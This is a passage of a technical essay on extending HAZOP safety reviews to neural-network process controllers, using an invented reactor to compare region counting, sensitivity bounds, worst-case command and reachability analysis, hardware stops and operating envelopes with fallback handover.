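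The estimate for the reactor is an extrapolation from this work. The experiments counted regions along lines and across planes, not in twelve dimensions, and none of the networks was a controller. The theorem also assumes that weights and thresholds stay moderate, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that there is no a priori reason why training must keep them so. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides evidence from a range of continuous control tasks, where the density of regions rose only moderately during training. But the researchers measured density along the paths that the trained controllers followed, and triggering conditions may lie far from those paths.

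Even the lower figure is too large for a list. Checking 4 × 10¹⁶ regions at a millisecond each would take about 1.3 million years, and the list would be too long for anyone to read. There are so many regions mostly because the network has many inputs. A network with 128 units and only three inputs would have about 350,000 regions, which a computer could check in six minutes at the same rate.

### Limited sensitivity

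Engineers can also generalise without counting regions if they know how steeply the commands can change. Suppose all readings and valve openings run from 0 to 1, and no opening can change by more than five times the largest change in any reading. This limit of 5 is the network's sensitivity bound, or Lipschitz constant. It is not unusually steep, since the PID loop's 5 points per degree also equal 5 on this scale if the temperature instrument spans 100 °C.

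If the engineers want to know every valve opening to within 0.05, each test covers readings up to 0.05/5 = 0.01 away in either direction. Each cell is then 0.02 wide, so each input's range divides into 50 intervals. Three inputs give 50³ = 125,000 cells, which take about two minutes to test at a millisecond each. Twelve inputs give 50¹², or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ cells, which would take nearly 8 billion years. The inference is valid in both cases, but with twelve inputs it still leaves too many cells to test.

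The engineers choose the tolerance, though, and a coarser one changes the result. Suppose they care only whether the coolant valve falls below 0.2 when the reactor is hot. If they test the centre of a cell 0.2 wide and find an opening of 0.7 or more, the bound guarantees at least 0.2 everywhere in that cell. With five cells per input, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, cells, which a computer could test in less than three days. The engineers would have to subdivide every cell whose test gave an opening between 0.2 and 0.7, so the total number of tests would depend on how often the network came close to the limit. If every cell eventually passed, they would know that this error never occurs and would not need to list its triggering conditions. A later section, on restricting the operating range, describes methods that reach such conclusions without testing cell by cell.

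The saving depends heavily on having a tight bound. An engineer can always calculate a bound from the weights by multiplying the maximum amplification of each layer, but the result is usually much higher than the network's steepest actual response. If the bound is 50 instead of 5, each input needs ten times as many cells, and twelve inputs need 10¹² times as many. Including past readings also increases the number of cells. With five samples per instrument, even the coarse grid has 5⁶⁰ cells, or about 9 × 10⁴¹.

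Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use limited sensitivity to design a controller. They train a network to imitate an MPC controller that tolerates disturbances up to a stated size, and they count the network's error as one of the disturbances. The error at a given state of the plant stays within a tolerance ε if the training data include a point within a distance

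δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

of it, where ε_D is the largest error at the training points and the two L's are the sensitivity bounds of the MPC controller and the network. Both bounds appear because both commands can drift apart between training points.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the training error is 0.01 and both bounds are 5. The distance is then 0.004, so each input needs 125 cells. Alsmeier and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulated stirred reactor with four state variables, for which this grid would have about 244 million points. With twelve variables it would have about 1.5 × 10²⁵ points, each requiring a solution of the MPC problem.

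Alsmeier and colleagues also require the nearby training point to lie in the same smooth neighbourhood as the state in question, because an MPC command can change abruptly where a different limit starts to bind. These neighbourhoods can have any shape, and a fine grid alone does not ensure that each contains a training point. Alsmeier and colleagues leave the grid spacing to heuristics or tuning.

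### Measurements that physics rules out

Most of the 10¹² combinations could never occur in a healthy plant, because the readings must satisfy mass and energy balances. If the feed is running and the coolant is shut, for example, the reactor cannot stay at a steady 80 °C. Suppose that four quantities, such as the feed flow, feed temperature, coolant flow and reactor temperature, determine the other eight readings, and that those eight vary no more steeply than the four do. The engineers then need to cover only four dimensions. With 50 cells per dimension, they would need 6.25 million tests, which would take under two hours.

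This is the most practical objection to the counting argument, and it would be decisive if triggering conditions occurred only in a healthy plant. But a HAZOP covers faults, which take the readings out of this thin region. If one of the twelve instruments can fail at any of its 50 levels, the number of tests rises to 3.75 billion, which would take 43 days. If any two can fail together, it rises to about 10¹², which would take 33 years. A HAZOP team might exclude two unrelated sensor failures as double jeopardy, but one failed input card can corrupt several readings at once.

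Faults in the process itself are harder to list. A leak, a fouled cooling surface or an unexpected reaction changes the balances, and therefore which combinations can occur. Engineers can extend the region they test to include the faults they have thought of, so the tests are only as complete as their list. A HAZOP team working out causes by hand has the same problem.

### Controllers under noise and small errors

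Learned controllers usually cope well with small disturbances in published tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) tests several of them and a conventional controller, LQI, on a non-minimum-phase process, whose output at first moves the wrong way after a command. The test applied a step disturbance of 0.20 at 15 seconds and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 at 20 seconds. All the controllers remained stable. TD3, a reinforcement learning method, returned to within 2% of the target in about 3.5 seconds, against 6 seconds for LQI, and held the output within the tightest range under noise. TD-MPC2, which plans ahead with a learned model, varied more once the noise began. Because these two learned controllers reacted differently to the same noise, a team could not assume that one network's test results apply to another.

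*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* reports average scores over many runs of a reactor. Each run was penalised for valve opening and for departures from the target concentration, so a perfect run would score zero. The learned controller had the best average, −0.84, and the lowest variance, 0.72. One alternative averaged −0.90 with a variance of 1.37, and the other, real-time optimisation, averaged −3.23 with a variance of 4.82. But because no run can score above zero, the learned controller's variance means that at least one of its runs scored about −1.7 or worse, twice as bad as its average. The summary figures do not show which run that was or what conditions produced it.

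Learned models can also lose accuracy gradually when instruments fail. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a learned simulator of a treatment plant. The researchers hid recent sensor readings in 64 test periods. A short outage of one sensor raised the error in predicted ammonium by 2.2%. In the longest outage, with several sensors missing, the error rose by 6.3% for ammonium and 9.6% for nitrate. The model did not control the plant, so the study does not show how a controller would have responded to the same gaps.

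Random tests like these can miss the worst case even for small errors. Suppose each of the twelve readings has an equal effect on the coolant valve and the sensitivity bound is 5. If every reading is wrong by 0.01 in the direction that closes the valve, the opening falls by 0.05. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is about 0.014. All twelve errors act to close the valve only once in 4,096 tries on average. This network is smooth enough that even the worst case is harmless, since a half-open valve cannot shut unless some reading moves by at least a tenth of its range, but in a steeper network this rare combination of errors could matter.

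Researchers who search for such alignments find them. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, looked for disturbed states that upset a controller even though it could reasonably be expected to respond sensibly to them. Their tests included the navigation loop of an F-16 aircraft and the movement of humanoid robots, but no process plant. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a disturbance may take several steps to show its effect, so an engineer who checks only the next command could miss it. Even without an attacker, a power supply fault or a hot day can push several plant instruments in the same direction.

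### The same complaint about ordinary software

Process engineers made this argument about conventional software long before neural networks. John Brazendale of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, described the failure modes of computer-based systems as "complex, very large in number, and not always predictable". In *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, Brazendale (1995) concluded that it was therefore impossible to test such a system fully, and that in use it might meet a set of inputs its designer had never tried. He gave the example that a valve could open at the wrong time.

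An industrial incident shows how an unlisted condition can upset ordinary software. Brazendale and Lloyd's *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems* describes a computer-controlled batch reactor whose programmers had been told to sound the alarm and leave all the controls as they were whenever an alarm occurred. A signal for low oil in a gearbox arrived just after reactant had been added to the batch, so the computer held the cooling water at a low flow. While the operators investigated the oil alarm, the reactor overheated and discharged its contents to the atmosphere. The plant had been through a HAZOP, but the safety specialist Trevor Kletz found that those involved did not understand what went on inside the computer.

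After the accident, anyone could describe the triggering condition briefly as any alarm while the batch needs more cooling. A HAZOP team that had known the programmers' rule could have found this condition beforehand, because the rule was short and applied to every alarm. The triggering conditions of a neural network may have no short description. A reviewer can ask why each rule in a program is there, but no engineer chose any of the 5,252 numbers in the reactor's network, which came from minimising a penalty.

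An advantage of the reactor's network over conventional software is that its output never jumps, so a successful test gives some evidence about nearby readings. Littlewood and colleagues trace much of the difficulty with software to its discrete logic, in which a tiny change of input can lead to a completely different action. A successful test of a conventional program with many branches may therefore give no such evidence, although the program has parts that a reviewer can understand and check separately.

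Engineers kept using software that they could not test fully. Brazendale recommended preventing mistakes through disciplined specification, design and maintenance instead of relying on final tests to find them all. An analysis of 34 incidents suggested that inadequate specification was the root cause of most control system failures, though he warned that the sample was too small for statistical conclusions. Brazendale's approach only partly works for a learned controller. Engineers can specify the penalty, the simulator and the valve limits, but if they could write down the right command for every set of readings, they would have little need to train a network.

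Experience with the software was often good even though nobody could test it fully. Littlewood and colleagues cite 288 computer-years of operation of the shutdown logic in Canadian-designed CANDU nuclear reactors, in which every computer failure was in the safe direction. They credit this largely to features such as continuous testing and self-checks, but point out that operating records of this size are far from enough to show that a system contains no dangerous design faults. They also write that in many cases the only safe course is to treat a changed program as a new one and evaluate it from the beginning. This advice is directly relevant to learned controllers because retraining can change every weight at once, so an operating record from before retraining may not apply afterwards.

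### The case that HAZOP needs a new form

Qi and colleagues object that machine learning systems are too complex for HAZOP in its usual form, which goes further than the complaint about testing. They base this on their view that HAZOP has succeeded on relatively simple systems and often does poorly on complex ones. They offer this as the starting point for a new method, not as the result of a trial in which a HAZOP team tried and failed to analyse such a system.

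Their method divides the system into three levels: the whole vehicle, the development of the machine learning, and the inside of the trained model. For the underwater vehicle, they define eleven nodes, including the labelling of training images and the choice of training settings. They redefine some of the usual guide words and add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". With these they find causes that an ordinary HAZOP would probably miss, such as mislabelled images, contaminated data and a learning rate that is too high. A team working on the reactor could use similar entries, such as "simulator omits fouling of the cooling surface" or "penalty for wasted steam too high".

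These entries explain how a network might become bad, but none gives the images on which the camera system would fail. Qi and colleagues have added types of cause to the list without finding triggering conditions. They say that the method aims to cover all potential hazards, but they do not compare its results with those of an ordinary HAZOP or with a record of failures. The probabilities in their model of how causes combine are only illustrative. The project behind their example also used deep reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's motion, but they left this out for lack of space, although it is the part that most resembles a process controller.

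At the top level, which covers the whole vehicle, their method largely follows ordinary HAZOP. One row pairs the deviation "no action" with an erratic trajectory and lists loss of sensor data as a cause. The row for the reactor's coolant line has the same form.

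## Assuming the controller can command anything

A HAZOP team can allow for the triggering conditions without finding them by assuming that the learned controller may send any command the valves can carry out, at any time. They enter "controller sends any command" as a single cause, which covers every combination of readings that could make the reactor's network shut the coolant valve. The team then works out what the network's errors could do to the plant, rather than why they happen.

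This any-output assumption is the most direct reply to the last section's argument, because a team can make it and still accept all four premises. The network may compute anything from its twelve readings, but it can affect the tank only through four valves. The assumption does not depend on the network's weights, so the analysis still applies after retraining if the new network controls the same valves.

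An entry this broad has no single consequence, so the team has to look for the worst ones. The team also needs somewhere to record them, because each HAZOP row normally belongs to one node and the network acts on several at once. The "global node" that Primatech describes is suitable, because teams use it to record causes that affect more than one section of the plant, such as a power failure.

### From commands to consequences

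The team first lists everything the controller can move, with its physical range and speed. On the invented reactor, all four valves travel from shut to fully open. Suppose operators lock shut a hand valve in the steam line once the reaction is running. The network's steam valve then has no effect until the next start-up, which the team studies separately. Suppose also that the vent changes the pressure but hardly affects the temperature. Then only the feed and coolant valves can overheat the tank in normal running.

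Next, the team moves each valve to each end of its travel, first alone and then in combination with the others. Setting each valve to shut, normal or fully open again gives 81 combinations, few enough to simulate one by one. For each, the team records how long the plant takes to reach the hazard and which safeguard acts first. The table gives the three most important cases for temperature, assuming a high-temperature alarm at 90 °C and constant heating rates. The last two columns matter only if the trip fails.

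| Command | Heating rate | Alarm (90 °C) | Trip (100 °C) | Latest start of full cooling (116 °C) | Runaway (120 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed fully open | 0.5 °C/min | 20 min | 40 min | 72 min | 80 min |
| Coolant shut | 1 °C/min | 10 min | 20 min | 36 min | 40 min |
| Both | 2 °C/min | 5 min | 10 min | 18 min | 20 min |

Each fault looks slow on its own. In the simulation, the two together raise the temperature by 2 °C a minute and cause a trip after 10 minutes. A team that added the two separate rates would expect 1.5 °C a minute and a trip after 13 minutes. The combined rate is higher than the sum because, when only the feed fault occurs, the coolant is still running and carries away some of the extra heat.

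The joint case also changes which safeguard the team can count on. Suppose operators need 10 minutes to notice an alarm, find the cause and act. They have 20 minutes between the alarm and the trip if only the feed valve is wide open, and 10 if only the coolant is shut, so the alarm gives them enough time in either case. If both faults occur together, they have only 5 minutes, and the trip is the first safeguard that will act in time.

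The team should check whether the event that upset the network, such as a faulty sensor, could also disable the safeguard. It can do this by repeating the analysis with each shared instrument failed in turn.

### Plants that respond in one direction

The procedure checks only the ends of each valve's travel and holds the commands constant. For some plants this is enough. Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems*, give the condition. Let x be the state of the plant, v its inputs and f(x, v) its state one step later. The plant is monotone if

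x ≤ x′ and v ≤ v′ together imply f(x, v) ≤ f(x′, v′).

For heat, this means that if one tank starts hotter than another and receives more heating, it is never the cooler of the two a minute later. Engineers may reverse a valve's scale so that "more" means less coolant, which makes the condition hold.

In a monotone reactor, a run with every valve held at its hottest setting stays at least as hot as a run with any other sequence of commands from the same state. It is at least as hot after the first minute, so it starts the second minute at least as hot and again receives at least as much heating, and the same reasoning applies to each later minute. If the reactor were monotone, a single ten-minute run with the coolant shut and the feed fully open would therefore set an upper limit on the temperature for all 1.2 × 10¹⁹ command patterns counted earlier, and for every intermediate opening. A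 second run at the coldest settings would set the lower limit. *Efficient Reachable Sets on Lie Groups* (2024) describes the same shortcut, in which two extreme simulations enclose everything a monotone plant can do.

The shortcut also works for uncertain properties of the plant. In *Robust Model Predictive Control Exploiting Monotonicity Properties*, Heinlein, Subramanian and Lucia (2024) run the model once with all uncertain quantities at their highest values and once with all at their lowest, so the number of runs does not grow with the number of uncertainties. They mention temperature control in buildings as an example of a monotone system.

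A stirred reactor is usually not monotone, and Heinlein and colleagues acknowledge that their own model of several such tanks in series is not. A hotter tank uses up its reactant faster, which leaves less to react later. Suppose the network holds the coolant valve fully open for an hour while feed continues to enter. The reaction slows and unreacted feed builds up. If the network then closes the valve, the tank warms and the stored reactant reacts along with the fresh feed, so the coldest setting in the first hour produces the highest temperature in the second.

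No row of the table would reveal this, because each run starts from normal conditions and keeps the same commands throughout. If the stored reactant made the temperature rise by 20 °C after the trip instead of the usual 4 °C, a trip at 100 °C would come too late to prevent a runaway. The team would have to simulate the two stages in order, and it would need to know the chemistry to think of doing so.

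### Switching, middling and slow commands

Some plants oscillate when disturbed, and a controller that moves a valve back and forth at the right moments can make the swings much larger. Suppose that after a sudden change in a valve the pressure overshoots its new resting value by 73% and then oscillates around it, each overshoot being 73% as large as the one before. If the valve stays at the end of its travel, the pressure deviates by at most 1.73 times the resting change. If the valve instead jumps to the opposite end each time the pressure turns, the swings add up, and the deviation approaches

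(1 + 0.73)/(1 − 0.73) ≈ 6.4 times the resting change.

A team that tested only constant commands would underestimate the worst case by a factor of nearly four.

For a linear plant, whose responses to separate inputs simply add, engineers can calculate this limit exactly by taking the plant's response to one very brief push and adding up its absolute value over time. *Computing Bounds on L∞-induced Norm for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2022) does this for a strongly damped example and obtains 0.3177. Its two quicker methods give safe upper estimates of 0.3536 and 0.3368, which are 11% and 6% too high. The paper also constructs a bad case, using an input that is always at one limit or the other and switches according to a simple rule.

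The extremes are therefore still enough in a linear plant, provided the team also considers when to switch between them. According to *On System Operators with Variation Bounding Properties* (2024), the number of sign changes in a response of the plant limits the number of switches in the worst-case input. For non-oscillating plants with one input and two state variables, *Reachability Analysis for Design Optimization* (2026) finds that at most one switch is necessary. If a valve can switch only on the minute, the team then has 20 sequences to simulate over ten minutes, compared with 1,024 if the number of switches is unlimited. But the one-switch result does not extend to larger plants or several inputs, so a team could not use it on the four-valve reactor.

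In nonlinear plants the worst command may lie between the extremes. Methane burns in air only at concentrations between about 5% and 15%. Suppose 5 units of methane enter a vessel every hour and a valve can admit up to 195 units of air. With the valve shut, the vessel contains only methane, and with it fully open, the mixture is 2.5% methane, so neither burns. With the valve a quarter open, the mixture is about 9% methane and can explode. A team that simulated the valve only fully shut and fully open would miss this hazard.

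A third difficulty is that damage can accumulate without any measurement crossing a limit. If the network lets the reactor's temperature swing between 75 °C and 85 °C every ten minutes, the wall goes through more than 52,000 heating cycles a year and may eventually crack. Even a long simulation would miss this if its model left out fatigue. The team has to add entries for wear, fatigue and corrosion, with inspection or a limit on the number of cycles as the safeguard.

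### Worst-case reachability

Worst-case reachability covers joint, switching and intermediate commands in a single calculation. The engineer first marks the failure states, which for the reactor are all those at 120 °C or above. The computer then works backwards, adding every state from which some command leads to failure within a minute, then every state from which some command leads into this larger set within a minute, and so on. After ten rounds, it has found every state from which some sequence of commands could cause a runaway within ten minutes. The model includes the trip, which closes the feed and opens the coolant above 100 °C whatever the network commands.

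Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain the more usual version of the problem. It asks from which states a controller doing its best could keep the plant safe. They assign each state a value, the smallest distance from failure that the plant reaches along its path. For the any-output assumption, the engineer minimises that value over all commands instead of maximising it:

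V(x) = the lowest value of (120 − T) that any sequence of commands can produce, starting from state x,

where T is the temperature in °C. If V(x) is positive, no sequence of commands can cause a runaway within the period considered.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, connect this calculation to neural networks. When a controller is too complicated to analyse exactly, they replace it with a box that is certain to contain its real outputs, and the calculation assumes the worst output in the box. The result is sound but conservative, and more so as the box gets looser. The any-output assumption uses the loosest box, the full travel of every valve. A later section covers tighter boxes, which require analysis of the network itself.

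The backward calculation saves a great deal of work because many sequences of commands lead to the same state, and the computer needs to continue from each state only once. Suppose a simple model of the reactor has two state variables, temperature and reactant concentration, each divided into 101 levels. That gives 10,201 states. Checking 81 valve combinations from each state over ten one-minute steps takes about 8.3 million simulated minutes, or 2.3 hours at a millisecond each. (The answer is approximate, since the grid has gaps between its points.)

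The saving disappears as the number of state variables grows. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates that a grid with 101 points per variable has more than 10¹² points for six variables and needs several terabytes to store one number per point. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at about five or six variables. Heinlein and colleagues use five variables for one stirred tank, four concentrations and a temperature. If a model of the invented reactor added pressure and level to these, its grid would need about 860 terabytes. A distillation column has far more variables.

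However, these variables describe the plant, not the network. Assuming the controller can command any output leaves only the plant's complexity in the problem, so the calculation would be no larger even for a network that also used past readings.

There are two main ways past the limit of six variables, and each has a drawback. The first is to train a neural network to approximate V. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tested this on a simulated drone with ten state variables. Depending on the setting, between 0.004% and 0.16% of test flights collided with the best method, and between 0.10% and 13.2% with an older learned method. These rates may be acceptable for some purposes, but *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that such learned methods carry no formal guarantee. A HAZOP team that relied on one would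 again have a network whose failures it could not list.

The second way is to enclose the plant's possible states in a box and move only two corners of the box forward. Heinlein and colleagues extend the monotone shortcut in this way to plants that are not monotone. They separate the influences that raise each variable from those that lower it. To find the highest possible reactant concentration, for example, they combine the highest earlier concentration with the lowest temperature. The result is always a safe overestimate, but the box contains combinations of values that the plant could never reach. The next step starts from these too, so the box can grow quickly, and a team might conclude that a safe plant could run away. Heinlein and colleagues still controlled a simulated series of five tanks, with 25 state variables and 20 uncertain parameters, without breaking its temperature limits.

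### Combined deviations in a styrene plant

*Toward HaZOP 4.0 approach for managing the complexities* (2020), a conference paper on an industrial styrene polymerisation reactor, tries to make combined deviations manageable for a HAZOP team. It criticises the usual assumption of "one failure at the time" and states that almost all major accidents involve multiple failures or domino effects. It proposes dynamic simulation, which follows the plant through time, to free the team from this assumption.

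Mokhtarname, Urbas and colleagues worked out the method in a follow-up study, *An artificial neural network approach to enrich HAZOP analysis of complex processes* (2024). They simulated upsets in a polymerisation plant by varying the causes of deviations, their sizes and their combinations. They scored the consequences with new indexes, ranked the scenarios with a sensitivity index and sorted them into three levels of severity. They then trained neural networks on the simulated results to predict the scores and severity levels. A HAZOP team could use these networks to assess nearly any combination of causes, at any size, without waiting for a new simulation.

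If a hypothetical plant has ten causes of deviation, each either absent or present at one of five sizes, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations. Simulating them at one second each would take nearly two years. A trained network could answer at once, which makes it an attractive shortcut.

The abstract of the 2024 study reports validation of the method on a real plant but gives no figure for the network's accuracy. An overall figure would not be enough anyway, since a network that classified 99% of the 60 million combinations correctly would still get about 600,000 wrong. It would matter greatly whether these were mild scenarios rated as severe or severe ones rated as mild. The team can reduce the risk by simulating every scenario the network ranks near the top, along with a random sample of the rest.

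Here the network only helps people analyse the plant and does not move any valves. Its errors can still leave a gap in the deviation list, but the team has time to check for them. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), a literature review, finds that most such tools are still concepts, prototypes or limited pilots.

### The price of assuming the worst

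The most obvious drawback of this assumption is its pessimism. The team gives the network no credit for good behaviour, so months of successful operation do not improve the result. If the joint fault is too fast for the operators, the plant needs a faster or more reliable safeguard even if the network never makes that error. The assumption also gives no estimate of how often bad commands occur, which engineers need when they decide how reliable the trip must be.

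There is some evidence that such caution raises the cost of control. In the study by Heinlein and colleagues, the controller that planned for the worst values of the uncertain parameters incurred 142% of the cost of one that knew the true values, averaged over 50 simulations of the five tanks. Allowing for later corrections in the plan reduced this to 122%. These increases come from uncertainty about the plant, not from a misbehaving controller. Assuming that the controller can command anything would probably raise the cost further, because it allows for no sensible corrections at all.

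The amount of work also grows with the number of valves. The crude oil unit at ENEOS, where the AI system adjusts 13 valves, has 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, combinations of shut, normal and fully open. Simulating them all at a minute each would take three years. Simulating only single and paired deviations would cover 338 cases in under six hours, but it would miss any hazard that needs three or more valves to go wrong together.

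The conclusions also depend on the plant model. In one five-tank simulation, Heinlein and colleagues set the reaction rates and the heat released to the extremes of a 30% uncertainty, and a controller that relied on the nominal model broke the temperature limits. If both quantities in the invented reactor were 30% higher than expected, and the heating rate rose in proportion, the tank would heat at about 3.4 °C a minute in the joint fault and reach the trip in just under six minutes instead of ten. The rise after the trip would grow from 4 °C to about 7 °C if it scaled the same way, which still leaves a safe margin. The team can check for this kind of model error by repeating the runs with pessimistic values.

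A plant model that leaves something out is harder to guard against. A simulation of Shell's Moerdijk plant built on its designers' mistaken belief about the catalyst would have shown no explosion for any command. Assuming the controller can output anything makes the list cover every command it could give, but doesn't add plant behavior that the model lacks.

### Limiting what the valves can do

Engineers can make this assumption less pessimistic by changing the hardware so that it cannot carry out the worst commands. A mechanical stop can keep the feed valve from opening past a fixed position. A stop on the coolant valve, or a small bypass pipe around it, can keep some coolant flowing even when the controller commands the valve shut.

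A simple formula that matches the three heating rates in the table shows the effect. Let c be the fraction of the normal coolant flow that is missing and f the extra feed, as a fraction of the most that the valve can add. The heating rate in °C a minute is

c + 0.5f + 0.5cf.

With c = 1 and f = 1 this gives 2 °C a minute. If one stop keeps at least 40% of the coolant flowing and another halves the extra feed, the worst values are c = 0.6 and f = 0.5, and the rate falls to 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 1 °C a minute. The worst joint fault is then no faster than losing the coolant alone was before. The trip comes after 20 minutes instead of 10. Operators have 10 minutes between the alarm and the trip, so the alarm becomes a usable safeguard again. Neither stop interferes with the trip, which moves both valves the other way.

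Limiting how fast a valve can move helps protect against oscillation. If a restriction in the actuator's air supply makes a valve take five minutes to travel end to end, no controller can move it through a full cycle in less than ten minutes, and faster resonances become much harder to excite. The team has to check that the trip can bypass the restriction, because otherwise the slow valve would delay the emergency response.

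Stops restrict the controller in ordinary operation too. The feed stop lowers the maximum production rate, and the minimum coolant flow makes start-up slower and wastes steam. Stops also need maintenance records, since a technician who removes one during a repair and forgets to replace it invalidates the analysis. But they work regardless of what the network computes or what its programmers change. A software limit is cheaper and easier to adjust, but it protects the plant only if the program that enforces it is working and the network cannot bypass it.

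## Restricting the operating range and proving limits within it

Engineers can also limit the conditions in which the learned controller may set the valves, without changing the valves themselves. They set a range for each measurement, and these ranges together form the operating envelope. The network acts only while every reading is inside its range, and a conventional fallback controller takes over when one is not. A HAZOP team then has to consider only the conditions inside the envelope that could trigger a hazardous command, and for some of these commands a computer can prove that there are none.

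### Setting the limits

Each limit of the envelope depends on the plant's safe operating limits and on the network's training data. Safe operating limits are the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels that the plant's engineers have judged unsafe to exceed. The envelope has to stop short of them so that the fallback controller has room to recover.

Suppose that on the invented reactor a program checks the readings once a minute. In the worst joint fault the tank heats by 2 °C a minute, so a temperature just under the limit at one check can be almost 2 °C over it at the next. When the fallback controller then applies full cooling, the temperature still rises another 4 °C before it falls. An upper limit of 90 °C therefore gives a peak of at most 96 °C, and the SIS does not have to trip. Without the envelope, the same fault causes a demand on the SIS after 10 minutes.

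The early handover also helps when reactant has built up because the network overcooled the tank for an hour. If cooling starts by 92 °C, the 20 °C rise assumed in that example gives a peak of 112 °C, which is still below the runaway temperature. This holds only if the reactor heats no faster than 2 °C a minute before the handover, but the built-up reactant might make it heat faster.

The data matter because a network has not been trained to control the process outside the conditions they cover. If engineers set the limits at the lowest and highest recorded values, one faulty record of 0 °C would widen the range. If they instead cut off the most extreme 1% at each end, and the twelve readings vary independently, at least one reading will be outside its range 22% of the time (1 − 0.98¹²), and the plant will be on the fallback controller for that time. Cutting off 0.01% at each end reduces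 this to about 21 hours a year, but allows conditions that were rare in the training data.

Suppose the engineers restrict the reactor's temperature to between 40 °C and 90 °C, half the instrument's 100 °C span. The conventional controller then handles start-up from cold. If they halve the other eleven ranges as well, the envelope has 1/2¹², or 1/4,096, of the original volume. Testing the original volume at ten levels per range needed 10¹² cells and 32 years. At the same cell width, the envelope has about 244 million cells, which take under three days to test.

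Each cell still covers 10 °C, though. If the engineers halve the cell width to get a more reliable test, the number of cells returns to 10¹² and the testing time to 32 years. Halving the ranges also does not make an exhaustive test feasible for a network that uses past readings as well as current ones, because such a network still has too many inputs.

### The checks before each decision

Before the network acts, a program can make other checks besides the range check. For example, it can compare each reading with the previous one. No fault the team simulated heats the reactor faster than 2 °C a minute, so a jump of 10 °C in a minute means that a sensor has failed or something is happening in the tank that the team did not foresee. In either case, the network should not act on the reading.

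Checking whether sensors agree requires redundancy. With three thermometers, the program can use the middle reading and hand over if either of the others differs from it by more than 2 °C. With only one thermometer, a heat balance gives a rougher check. The heat the coolant carries away, calculated from its flow and temperature rise, should roughly match the heat the reaction gives off at the current feed rate.

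A combination of readings can be unfamiliar even when each one is ordinary. On the reactor, feed and coolant flow normally rise together. Let a and b be their distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and suppose that their correlation is 0.95. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is then

d² = (a² − 1.9ab + b²) / 0.0975.

If both flows are two standard deviations above average, d² is 4.1, which is unremarkable. If the feed is two standard deviations above average and the coolant two below, d² is 160, although each reading is no farther from its average than before.

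The engineers still have to choose the value of d² at which to hand over. If the flows follow a normal distribution and each minute's readings are independent, the chance that ordinary variation pushes d² above a threshold D is e^(−D/2). A threshold of 26.3 then gives about one false handover a year. If the coolant flow has a standard deviation of 10% and the flow meter starts to read 16% low, the check misses the error nearly half the time. If the meter reads only 10% low, the check misses the error more than 95% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more errors but cause more false handovers.

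Repeated checks help with a persistent fault. If misses were independent from minute to minute, an error with a 46% chance of being missed at each check would be missed five times in a row only 2% of the time. But real flows drift slowly, so an error missed at one check is likely to be missed at the next.

This kind of check detects readings that differ from the training data, but a network may respond sensibly to an unfamiliar combination of readings and still fail on a familiar one. The check therefore reduces the risk from conditions absent from the training data but provides no evidence about the network's behaviour in the rest of the envelope.

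### What can still go wrong inside the envelope

An envelope that sets a separate range for each reading is a box, and a box fits correlated data badly. Suppose feed and coolant flow each run from 0 to 1, and the coolant is always within 0.1 of the feed in the training data. The data then fill a diagonal band that covers 19% of the square. If the twelve readings form six such pairs, the data fill 0.19⁶, or about one part in 21,000, of the box, and the network has not been trained on the rest.

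The empty corners matter because faults lead there. A blocked coolant filter, for example, would produce high feed with low coolant, and both readings can be within their ranges. Engineers can cut off such corners with a joint limit, such as "coolant flow at least feed flow minus 0.1". However, this limit may also cause a handover during a legitimate production change in which the feed rises a little before the coolant does. Engineers also have to know which readings move together, and every new joint limit must be reviewed when the plant changes.

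Some failures happen entirely inside the envelope. The temperature swings between 75 °C and 85 °C that could crack the reactor's wall are well within the limits. The hour of overcooling that lets reactant build up is too, because the temperature, the coolant flow and the feed can each stay in range while the tank's contents become more dangerous. The engineers would need a limit on a quantity that depends on past values, such as the total feed over the last hour minus the amount that should have reacted. They could set such a limit only if someone had identified the hazard, and HAZOP teams sometimes fail to do that.

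### Handover to the fallback controller

The fallback controller has to take over a plant that is already in trouble, often with valves in positions it would not have set. A HAZOP team can treat the handover as a function with its own design intent and apply guide words to it, as in these rows for the reactor.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handover | Checking program stops | Network keeps control outside the envelope | Timer that switches to fallback when the checks stop |
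| Late handover | Temperature limit too close to the trip | SIS has to act | Wider margin below 100 °C |
| Part of handover | Coolant valve switches over but feed valve does not | Two controllers work against each other | One switch for all four valves |
| Valve jumps at handover | Fallback's accumulated error has built up on standby | Coolant valve may stay shut on a hot reactor | Standby controller follows the actual valve positions |
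| Repeated handover | Temperature hovers around 90 °C | Control changes back and forth every few minutes | Network returns only after 30 minutes below 85 °C |

The fourth row is a form of windup. While the network runs the plant, the PID controller still compares the temperature with its own target and adds up the error, though its output is not used. If the network has held the tank at 78 °C for a day to save steam, the PID controller has accumulated a day's worth of error that pushes it to close the coolant valve. A standard remedy is to reset the standby controller's total continually so that its output would match the current valve position.

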